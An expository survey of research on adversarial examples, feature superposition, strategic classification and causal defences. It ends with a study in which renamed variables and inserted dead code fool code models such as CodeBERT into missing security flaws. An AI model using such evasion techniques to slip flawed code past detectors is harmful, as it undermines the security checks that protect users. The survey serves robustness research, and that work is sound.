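Miller and colleagues prove that a method for designing classifiers that reward improvement could also be used to work out what causes what, with one use per causal link. Designing such classifiers must therefore be at least as hard as causal inference, which generally cannot be done from observational data alone. The theorem assumes that, wherever A causes B, some change to A would raise B on average, and they prove that this assumption holds for a broad family of causal models. They add that the task is still possible, since a company could run experiments, but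 that methods which avoid causal questions are unlikely to work.

It might seem that a classifier would encourage improvement as long as it used only features that cause the label. Miller and colleagues show that the costs matter as well. Suppose practice raises an applicant's skill, skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the score, which is an effect of skill and not a cause. The applicant can practise, cheat on the test, or do some of both. Write s for the extra practice and t for the direct change to the score, and let the cost be

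$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^2 - st + 1.25\,t^2\right)$$

The middle term lowers the cost of cheating for someone who has also practised, perhaps because a weak applicant with a high score attracts suspicion. Raising the score by 1 through cheating alone costs 0.625. Adding half a unit of practice reduces the total cost to 0.5, and this combination is the applicant's best response. Skill rises by half a unit, although the company never measured practice and the applicant cheated. Without the middle term, the applicant would only cheat and skill would stay the same.

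A company that accepted only features people cannot change would lose the good responses along with the bad. Miller and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers built to resist every kind of adaptation can be too conservative and impose social costs. They add that the term "gaming" usually reflects the view of whoever runs the system, and that some scholars consider influencing an automated decision a legitimate way to exercise control over it. So whether a changeable feature is legitimate depends on the system's purpose as well as on cause and effect.

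The theory has had little practical use so far. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which extends the usual model to cases where changing a feature can change the outcome, describes the field as still far from ready for real social settings. Spam filtering is easier because its designers already know that adding the word "meeting" to a spam message does not make it legitimate.

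## Why fragile features cannot be removed one by one

The designer of a spam filter can set the weight of "meeting" to zero without changing any other weight. Features in an image classifier are harder to remove separately. Tools that display a network's internal features may help a designer find the ones an attacker can reverse, but deleting a feature can cause new errors on other images. It can also damage features worth keeping, either because they draw on the same parts of the picture or because the network stores them in overlapping form.

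### Errors that move from image to image

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for fragile features that cause errors on unaltered photographs. They ran two networks of the same design on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. One network was trained normally and the other adversarially, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. They sorted the photographs by which network classified them correctly.

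| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The ordinary network was more accurate overall, but the robust one correctly classified 2,140 photographs that the ordinary one got wrong. Zhang and colleagues call these photographs "jammed". They argue that the ordinary network detects enough of the real content to classify them, but that a fragile feature points to the wrong class and outweighs that content. Such a feature can still be useful on average. Across the six pairs of networks in their main comparison, 4.3% to 5.0% of the photographs were jammed.

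To test this explanation, they filtered the fine detail out of each photograph. The ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed photographs rose from 0% to 31.8%. On the 5,002 photographs that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail therefore seems to mislead the network on the jammed photographs and help it on the other 5,002.

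Part of this contrast follows from how the groups were chosen. The ordinary network misclassifies every jammed photograph before any alteration, so altering them can only raise its score. The reverse is true for the other group. Painting over a thin border, which leaves the fine detail elsewhere intact, also led the network to classify some jammed photographs correctly. Many of them may be borderline cases, where various small disturbances can change the network's answer.

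Either way, filtering is a poor remedy. The weaker filter corrects about 680 jammed photographs but introduces errors on about 4,900 that both networks had classified correctly, lowering accuracy on that group to 85.1%.

The fine detail of a jammed photograph rarely produces the wrong label when moved to another picture, which makes it hard for a designer to recognise and delete only the harmful detail. Zhang and colleagues combined this detail with the coarse content of a photograph that both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of these hybrids received the jammed photograph's wrong label, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The procedure did not cause this low rate, because jammed photographs that were taken apart and put back together kept their wrong label 99.9% of the time.

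They conclude that the detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the picture it came from. If so, a designer can't compile a list of harmful textures and filter them out. But the test was demanding, because the photographs that received the detail were easy to classify and the network usually got them right from coarse content alone. Detail that could change the network's answer on an ambiguous picture might have no effect on these.

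The last experiment cropped 2% of each photograph from the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size. Of the 2,140 jammed photographs, 738 were no longer jammed, but 873 others became jammed. An 8% crop left only a little over half of the original group jammed, yet the total number of jammed photographs rose to 2,291. A designer who checked only the original 2,140 would see many corrected and might wrongly conclude that cropping works.

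The total depends on the two networks' accuracy and how often they agree. If a slight crop changes neither by much, the total has to stay about the same, even if many of the individual photographs counted in it change. This makes the result, which Zhang and colleagues call a paradox, less surprising than it sounds.

Whether a photograph is jammed depends on the robust network used, and this limits what these experiments can show. Across 17 robust networks, the share of jammed photographs ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%, but which photographs were jammed varied. When two robust networks had the same design but different training budgets, 40% to 47% of the photographs jammed under either were jammed under both. For networks of different designs, the figure was usually below 15%.

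Any two separately trained networks make some different mistakes. Comparing two ordinary networks with different random starting parameters would show how many of the 2,140 disagreements arise this way. Without this comparison, the count is an upper limit on the errors that fragile features explain in this pair of networks. The count also does not identify any particular fragile feature.

### Fragile parts of recognisable patterns

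Suppose a designer does locate a fragile feature. Whether deleting it is safe depends partly on what it responds to. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguished three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are fragile and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Seen in isolation, the part may look meaningless.
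- Type C features are fragile and respond to something unrelated that happens to predict the label in the dataset.

Deleting a type C feature would reduce accuracy somewhat but leave the recognisable patterns intact, whereas deleting a type B feature removes part of the evidence that the picture shows a dog. Springer and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks learn many type B features.

They tested this by combining the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on attacked images with random target labels, so that it would rely on fragile features, and tested it on robustified images, where only robust features should predict the label. If every fragile feature were of type C, the classifier should have done no better than chance. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on ImageNet-9, which has nine kinds of animal, so chance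 is about 11%.

A repeat of the test controlled for the leakage of robust features by relabelling each class as one fixed other class. The scores fell to between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10 and between 22% and 24% on ImageNet-9. Leakage could therefore explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. However, this version also understates the effect, because any robust features the classifier learns lower its score. The ImageNet-9 result is stronger evidence for type B features.

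Crawford and colleagues later found that networks trained on robustified images learn fragile features again. This weakens the test, which assumes that such images contain no useful fragile patterns. If the robustified test images also contained fragile patterns, a classifier could beat chance without any type B features. Above-chance scores would then mean that the method fails to separate the two kinds of feature, which would still be a problem for a defender who wanted to use it.

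Springer and colleagues also tested which features different networks share. An ordinary network scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network, and 79.9% on images rebuilt from those of a very slightly robust network, trained with a budget of 1/16. They suggest that one robust pattern has many fragile parts and that each network learns its own selection of them. If that is right, a designer who deletes the nose texture and retrains may get a network that relies on the fur or the paws instead.

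### Three features in two dimensions

Features that are unrelated in the picture can still interfere with each other inside the network. A layer outputs a list of numbers, whose length is the layer's dimension. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. The layer's output is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

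A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. This works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, each with a strength of 0 when absent and 1 when present:

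- whiskers, in the direction (1, 0)
- grass, in the direction (0.5, 0.87)
- a fence, in the direction (0.5, −0.87)

To detect whiskers, the next layer reads the first number. If w, g and f are the strengths of whiskers, grass and fence, that number is

$$w + 0.5\,g + 0.5\,f$$

The network detects whiskers when the reading is above 0.6. A picture with only grass and a picture with only a fence each give 0.5, so the network correctly detects no whiskers in either.

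If an attacker raises each strength by 0.1 in the picture of grass, the reading becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the network detects whiskers. If whiskers had a dimension of their own, the reading would have been 0.1. The attack works because the three small changes, none of which would be enough alone, add to the overlap already present in the picture.

With more features, the small changes matter more. In general, the reading for feature j is

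$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

where a is the strength of a feature, v is its direction, and v_i · v_j measures how much two directions overlap. If a feature overlaps 100 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker can raise every strength by 0.05, the reading rises by 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55. Without the overlaps it would rise by 0.05.

In the same example, deleting a feature can cause errors. Suppose the designer decides that grass is illegitimate and removes its direction by subtracting the component of the layer's output along (0.5, 0.87). Whiskers and fence then both become (0.75, −0.43). A picture with only a fence now gives the same whiskers reading, 0.75, as a picture with whiskers, so the network falsely detects whiskers in pictures of fences.

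In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general difficulty with editing networks, because changing the output along one direction also changes what the network reads along every direction that overlaps it. In a wide layer, one deletion may do little damage. With overlaps of 0.1, removing one direction would change the other readings by only about 0.01. But the damage may not stay small if a designer removes hundreds of fragile features.

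### Does overlap make networks vulnerable?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the originals. When the features are made rarer, a network learns to store more of them. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with a perturbation one tenth as long as the average input. The networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped when the features lay in opposite pairs.

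They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

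Nobody knows how to set the level of superposition in a real image network, so for ResNet18, a common design, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training. They also could not count the features directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions in a large learned set. The autoencoder rebuilt the outputs of robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more of these directions than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the one-step fast gradient sign method.

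Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. The ResNet18 experiment gives only limited support for this. Adversarial training makes the network's layers easier to rebuild, but it also changes many other things in the network, so the experiment does not show that reduced overlap is what makes the network robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could recalculate the correct label after every attack. This rules out perturbations that really do change the class. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. For a perturbation of limited Euclidean length, the best way to move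 the answer from class j to class k is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attack also changes the evidence for other classes, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with w_k − w_j.

Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. Since the network is linear, an attack that follows its gradient should come close to this formula anyway, so the interventions are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept just one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did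 not change the evidence for that class.

The same experiments suggest that attacks can transfer between networks because correlations in the data constrain how the networks store features, giving them the same weakness. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

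Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between classes in this layer predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights shrank the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

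However, Shi and colleagues point out that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the layer narrowed. Networks with only ten dimensions in that layer were still easy to attack, even though overlaps there no longer predicted much about the attacks. Their vulnerability must have come largely from elsewhere, possibly from overlaps in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure.

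If overlap contributes to fragility, whether a feature is fragile depends partly on the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust when a network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile when it overlaps them. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature as a function of the input. Two networks that read the same pattern through different overlaps compute different functions, and one may be robust while the other is not. A designer therefore can't decide which patterns to delete by studying the photographs alone.

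### What adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap between features because it makes a network drop its fragile ones, leaving fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis and decided in advance which features would be fragile. Of the 100 features, 30 had strengths of up to 6 and 70 had strengths of up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. At two of those levels, the ordinary network kept all 100.

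The set-up makes this clean result easy to obtain. The network's loss is the squared error of its reconstruction, so a feature 30 times weaker counts about 900 times less. When each feature is present 20% of the time, the attacker's budget is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a weak feature can take. The network therefore gains very little from keeping features that the attacker can swamp. The task also has no labels, so "fragile" here means faint rather than "predictive but reversible". Elimadi acknowledges that the categories are approximate and that the account still needs testing on real networks.

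Other evidence suggests the explanation does not always hold. In a 2025 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features networks effectively use. Adversarial training reduced the estimate when the task was complex or the network small, but increased it when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. Both this estimate and the ResNet18 measurements depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's real features, which is uncertain.

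### Sufficient and necessary causes

The toy experiments support the claim that overlap can produce vulnerability by itself, at least in networks with too few dimensions for their task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only this, and not that vulnerability requires overlap.

A classifier can be vulnerable to attack even when its features do not overlap. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, the classifier has two measurements and can give each its own dimension, but it still gets every animal wrong when an attacker shifts the faint measurement by 0.1. Deep networks trained on photographs may both overlap their features and rely on faint ones, and the studies so far do not show how much each weakness contributes.

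The answer would affect what a defender should do. If overlap is the main cause, a network that stored the same features with less overlap could become robust without losing the information they carry. If the main cause is that the features are faint, rearranging them would not help. In the toy task, Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlap by adding dimensions, which also gave the network more capacity. Shi and colleagues describe as unresolved whether reducing overlap in a network of fixed capacity can make it more robust while preserving its performance.

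## Sorting features by cause

A defender could select features by how they relate to the label in the world, instead of deleting fragile features from a trained network. This approach would keep features that are causally related to the label and discard those that merely correlate with it.

Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, illustrate the reasoning with sea turtles and tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles show blue water, while tortoises appear in many settings, so a network can tell them apart by the background. This fails on a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach. A marine biologist would instead use the shape of the feet and shell, which stays the same in any setting. *Causal Regularization* (2019) reported a growing belief that models need causal knowledge to work across domains.

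*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for predicting an outcome from only the variables that directly cause it. Its system, cDEEP, does this for intensive-care patients. The argument assumes that new conditions may alter any of the input variables but not the effect of the causes on the outcome. Under that assumption, a predictor that uses only direct causes has the best worst-case performance.

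This worst-case guarantee concerns changes in the world. A predictor that uses blood pressure remains correct when a doctor lowers a patient's blood pressure, because the patient's risk changes too. But if an attacker edits the recorded blood pressure, the prediction changes while the patient's risk stays the same. Similarly, an adversarial perturbation changes the picture of an animal without changing the animal. A causal feature is therefore safe only if the attacker cannot change the classifier's measurement of it.

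### What causal discovery can infer

Causal discovery takes a table with one row per case and one column per variable. It returns a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, or a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. Many methods look for conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one of them does not help predict the other. These methods usually assume that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones, and that causal effects do not cancel out exactly.

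Suppose a factory records whether each machine vibrates, whether it has a fault and whether it runs hot. Half of the machines have a fault. Vibration matches the fault in 90% of machines, meaning that both are present or both are absent. Heat also matches the fault in 90% of machines. Vibration and heat match each other in 82% of machines, but among machines with a fault, those that vibrate are just as likely to run hot as those that don't. The same is true among machines without a fault.

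At least three graphs produce exactly these data. Vibration might loosen a part, causing a fault that then generates heat. Heat might cause the fault, which then produces vibration. Or the fault might have some other origin and cause both. In each case, the probability of any combination of the three variables is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9^{\,m}\times 0.1^{\,2-m}$$

where m is how many of the two measurements match the fault. No amount of observation can choose between the graphs, because they agree on every probability.

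The engineers can distinguish between these explanations by deliberately shaking some machines. The share with a fault will rise to 90% only if vibration causes faults.

| Causal graph | Causes a defender would keep | Faulty when engineers force vibration | Faulty when engineers force heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration → fault → heat | Vibration | 90% | 50% |
| Heat → fault → vibration | Heat | 50% | 90% |
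| Vibration ← fault → heat | Neither | 50% | 50% |

Observation can still rule out some graphs. If vibration and heat caused faults independently of each other, they would not match 82% of the time. With further assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form for the effects, observation can sometimes also determine the direction of an arrow.

Attackers can use causal discovery too. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, attack classifiers that work on tables, where changing one entry alone can produce an implausible row. Their method learns approximate causal graphs from the data, and functions that predict each variable from its causes. When the attack changes a variable such as income, it also adjusts the variables that depend on it, such as tax bracket. It outperformed existing attacks in 45 of 50 test configurations. A defender who checks rows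 for causal consistency may therefore miss this kind of attack.

### From pixels to causal variables

The columns in the factory's table are meaningful variables that an engineer can change, whereas the columns for a photograph would be pixel values. A given pixel may show part of an ear in one picture and a wall in the next, and turning the camera slightly changes almost every pixel without changing the scene, so arrows between pixels would not describe how anything in the scene works.

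The direction of causation is also a problem. If the label records which animal was photographed, then the animal caused the picture. The ears, fur and nose texture are effects of the animal being a dog, so a defender who kept only causes of the label would have no features left.

Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) avoid this with a broader definition. In *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, they count as causal every feature in the label's "Markov blanket", which consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once a classifier has these features, the rest add no information about the label. In their hiring example, a degree from a prestigious university may correlate with success at work, but the skills a candidate has acquired matter more, so selecting causal features should be fairer.

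The Markov blanket, however, is defined by how well features predict the label under the conditions that produced the data, so a feature in the blanket may not predict the label under other conditions. If the label records the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, for example, the chest tube belongs in the blanket, yet it fails as a predictor in an emergency department.

Liu and colleagues instead say that, for an existing dataset, it is most natural to treat the pixels as the cause of the label, because annotators choose the label after looking at the picture. A causal feature is then anything in the picture that affects the annotator's choice. This definition excludes perturbations nobody can see, but only because it now depends on what humans recognise. It would also count blue water as causal if hurried annotators used it to identify sea turtles. And it does not apply to a medical scan whose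 label comes from a laboratory test.

One could instead try to recover variables such as the animal's shape and the lighting from the pixels, then look for causal relations between them. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) sets out this programme. But many sets of variables fit unlabelled pictures equally well.

Suppose that two factors determine every picture in a collection, the animal's size s and the brightness of the light b. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Now define

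$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures u and v are also independent, with the same normal distributions as s and b. Since s and b can be calculated from u and v, either pair describes equally well how the pictures arise. An algorithm given only the pictures therefore has no basis for choosing size and brightness over the two mixtures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that unsupervised learning cannot separate the underlying factors without assumptions about the model and the data.

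Interventions can supply the missing information. Suppose a photographer takes a second collection with more varied lighting, so that the variance of b rises to 4 while s stays the same. Size and brightness remain independent, but u and v now have a correlation of −0.6. An algorithm given the information that the photographer changed only one factor can therefore reject the mixtures.

The photographer could do this because lighting is easy to recognise and control. Nobody knows what to change in the world to alter an inscrutable feature. A researcher can add the pattern to an image file, but this tests only how the network responds to the pattern.

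### Causes of the label and causes of the output

Researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like. One measure that Moraffah and colleagues describe sets an input x_i to a chosen value α and compares the average output y with a baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)\,] - \text{baseline}$$

The notation "do" means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. Setting x_i shows how it affects the network's output, but not whether it is causally related to the correct label. If a network relies on a hospital's metal token, removing the token would change the output substantially, even though the token has no effect on patients' lungs.

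By this measure, every successful adversarial perturbation is causal, since adding it is an intervention that changes the network's output. A defence that keeps whatever has a causal effect on the output would therefore also keep the patterns attackers use. Three defences from the causal literature show how easily the two meanings become confused.

### Detecting attacks by removing filters

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The method examines the filters in the last convolutional layer of an image network, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. It removes one filter at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

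$$CI = P - P'$$

P is the probability with all filters in place, and P′ is the probability without the filter. Debbi calls the filter causal if CI (for "counterfactual information") is positive. The method also calculates these scores for each class's prototype, the image that the network classifies most confidently. An input is suspicious if its scores do not resemble those of its predicted class.

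Debbi tested this on 6,000 ImageNet photographs, using the standard network VGG16 and a budget of 8. An image passed the main test if its predicted class was among the five whose prototypes had the most similar scores. The test flagged 85.75% of images attacked with targeted projected gradient descent and 91.43% of those attacked with the targeted fast gradient sign method.

The test also raised false alarms on about 30% of ordinary photographs, passing only 4,211 of the 6,000 clean images. If one image in a hundred were attacked with targeted projected gradient descent, only about 3% of alarms would be real. Another test, based on the most important filters that an image and its prototype share, passed at most 1,675 of the clean images.

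The results for two other attacks are hard to interpret. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for small perturbations, the reported detection rates of 33.86% and 31.70% match the share of images that passed the test, not the share it flagged. The rates would be about 66% and 68% if they were calculated as they were for the other attacks. The reported rate for the second attack, Square, matches neither share.

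The method detected all the images attacked with the basic iterative method, a close relative of projected gradient descent, because none of the network's filters had a positive score for those images. The attack may have made the network so confident that removing a single filter no longer lowered the probability. If so, an attacker could try to evade detection by stopping the attack earlier. Debbi did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to match the scores of the target class's prototype.

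The scores measure only which filters cause the network's answer. If a fragile pattern activates the filters for "cat", those filters cause the answer "cat" even when the picture shows a dog. Debbi's results suggest that common attacks often activate filters in unusual combinations, which could help detect them. But the results do not show that filters with positive scores respond to legitimate features.

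### Using the attack as an instrument

Economists can use an "instrument" to estimate a causal effect when they cannot measure everything that might distort the estimate. For example, people with more education earn more, but ability and family background may affect both. David Card used distance to the nearest college as an instrument. Living near a college makes people more likely to continue their education, and presumably affects their earnings only for that reason. If living nearby added half a year of education and 4% to earnings, each year of education would add about 8%.

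An instrument has to meet three conditions:

- It influences the supposed cause.
- It has no connection with the hidden factors.
- It affects the outcome only through the supposed cause.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, apply this idea to networks that have already undergone adversarial training. Their instrument is the change that an attack produces in the network's internal features:

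$$Z = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$$

Here F(x) is the output of the last convolutional layer for image x, and δ is the perturbation. Kim and colleagues then train two small networks against each other. One learns to turn the attacked features into features that give the correct label, while the other learns to find changes that make this as hard as possible. Kim and colleagues call the corrected features causal.

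The correction requires both the attacked image and the original, but a deployed classifier has only the image it receives. Kim and colleagues therefore use the correction only in training. They search for a small change to the original image that leads the network to the same predictions as the corrected features. They then add a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the network's predictions on attacked images towards its predictions on the changed image.

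They tested the method on three sets of small photographs, with three network designs and five kinds of adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. For example, adding the penalty to ordinary adversarial training raised a large network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 49.5%. With the strongest of the five kinds of training, the same network improved from 50.3% to 51.3%. Clean accuracy fell in 32 of the 45 combinations, by up to 2.6 points.

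These tests are more convincing than Debbi's. The attacks had full access to the network, and the two auxiliary networks are used only during training, so an informed attacker has no separate detector to evade.

The causal interpretation is weaker than the results. An attacker calculates δ from the image, its correct label and the network, so Z is unlikely to be independent of hidden factors that affect all three. Kim and colleagues argue that Z has no direct connection with the outcome because the network's accuracy is 0.0% when it receives Z alone. But with ten equally common classes, an uninformative input would give about 10% accuracy. An accuracy of zero suggests that Z carries information about the correct label and steers the network away from it, as one would expect of an attack. The method may improve adversarial training, but this does not show that it isolates the causes of anything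 outside the network.

### Adding noise to a narrow channel

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, start from the information bottleneck, a training method that makes a network's internal summary of an image as brief as possible while still predicting the label. To this they add a causal term:

$$-\,I(Z;Y) + \alpha\, I(Z;X) + \beta\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert$$

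In this formula, Z is the internal summary, X the image and Y the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and α and β set the strengths of the penalties. The causal term uses random noise as an instrument. For each noise sample r_i, the weight w_i is the resulting change in the network's output divided by r_i. Training penalises differences between these weights.

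The method uses a causal graph in which an image's "style", such as its background or colours, affects both the image and the prediction. The defence does not discover which features are causal, because Hua and colleagues draw the graph from outside knowledge and assume that style is non-robust and content is robust. They say they have no way to learn causal structure from data as complex as images.

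Unlike Kim and colleagues' attack, the noise is independent of the image, which makes it a better instrument in that respect. But it only shows how the network's output responds to changes in its own internal features. If a network's output were 100 times a single feature, the weight would be 100 for every noise sample and the causal term would be zero, even though changing that feature by 0.1 would change the output by 10. The causal term therefore does not discourage such sensitivity, though the bottleneck may.

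The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Only the last row uses adversarial training. An earlier method, causal intervention by instrumental variable (CiiV), applies a similar idea to the image itself.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.06% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| Information bottleneck | 91.93% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
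| CiiV | 89.50% | 33.62% | 26.33% |
| Bottleneck with causal term | 91.76% | 35.89% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial training | 85.39% | 61.20% | Not reported |

The causal term improved on the plain bottleneck but fell far short of adversarial training, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. They also list the linear causal model as a shortcoming, because deep networks are highly non-linear.

Some of the remaining robustness may come from weak attacks. An attacker without access to the network reduced accuracy to 36.02%, so full access gave almost no advantage. This can be a sign that the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another seven points. Hua and colleagues describe one other test as adaptive, but it is a standard Carlini–Wagner attack with 20 steps, and they don't mention adapting it to the defence. An attacker who knew how the defence worked might, for instance, average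 the gradient over many noise samples.

### Features that stay predictive across environments

If drawing a causal graph is too difficult, a defender can look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in several environments, such as different hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn such features directly:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimises } R_e(\,\cdot\circ\Phi)\text{ for every } e$$

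Φ turns an image into features, w classifies those features, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment.

Suppose a shadow on an X-ray matches the diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital, while a marking matches it 95% of the time at one hospital and 85% at another. Ordinary training on data from both hospitals would favour the marking, which is right 90% of the time on average. The network would then fail at a third hospital where the marking matches only 20% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation would keep the shadow and reject the marking, because the best way to use the marking differs between the first two hospitals.

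Suppose a second marking matches the diagnosis 85% of the time at the first hospital and 95% at the second, and the two markings make their errors independently. Each marking is unstable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the diagnosis at both hospitals. A classifier that uses the sum, and guesses when the markings disagree, is right 90% of the time at both. The method would therefore accept the sum, even though the classifier could be right only 20% of the time at the third hospital.

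*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proved a general version of this problem. Even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training environments than unstable features. In non-linear settings, it can fail when the new data differ too much from the training environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on standard image benchmarks as methods designed to generalize to new environments.

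A more direct test is to have researchers choose the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for tabular data in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* and found that predictors using all the features did better in new domains than those using only the causal ones. The intensive-care study, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, similarly reports that cDEEP did even better with all the variables than when it was restricted to direct causes. The paper suggests that the other variables may contain information that the causal ones miss.

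This is compatible with the theorem about worst cases. A non-causal feature that is right 95% of the time in one domain and 85% in the next has become less reliable, but it is still more accurate than a causal feature that is right 80% of the time in both. Discarding the non-causal feature helps only if its accuracy falls below 80%. The changes between Nastl and Hardt's domains were evidently not severe enough for discarding such features to help.

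An attacker looks for the most damaging change available, whereas differences between hospitals are not chosen to cause errors. The findings about new domains therefore do not show that non-causal features are safe under attack. Stability across hospitals does not show that a feature is robust either, because no hospital supplies deliberately perturbed images. A fragile pattern could predict the label equally well in every hospital and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. A defender could treat attacked images as another environment, as the earlier method CausalAdv does, but Debbi notes that this amounts to a variant of adversarial training.

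### When the harmless changes are known

Source code is a more promising domain than images. A programmer can rename variables or add code that never runs without changing what the program does. A defender therefore knows in advance that features such as variable names should not affect the model's prediction.

*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) uses this to study networks that detect security flaws. One example is a program with a memory leak, meaning that it fails to release memory it has reserved. A network called CodeBERT gave the program a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After the researchers renamed the variables, the probability dropped to 23%, although the leak was still there.

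Random changes to the code had little effect, so the researchers chose changes deliberately. They either gave vulnerable functions variable names common in safe code, and vice versa, or inserted code that never runs, containing calls to library functions typical of the other class. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws found, and runs from 0 to 1. On Devign, a dataset of 27,318 functions from two projects, random unused code lowered the score of a network called UniXcoder from 0.63 to 0.62, while the chosen library calls lowered it to 0.34.

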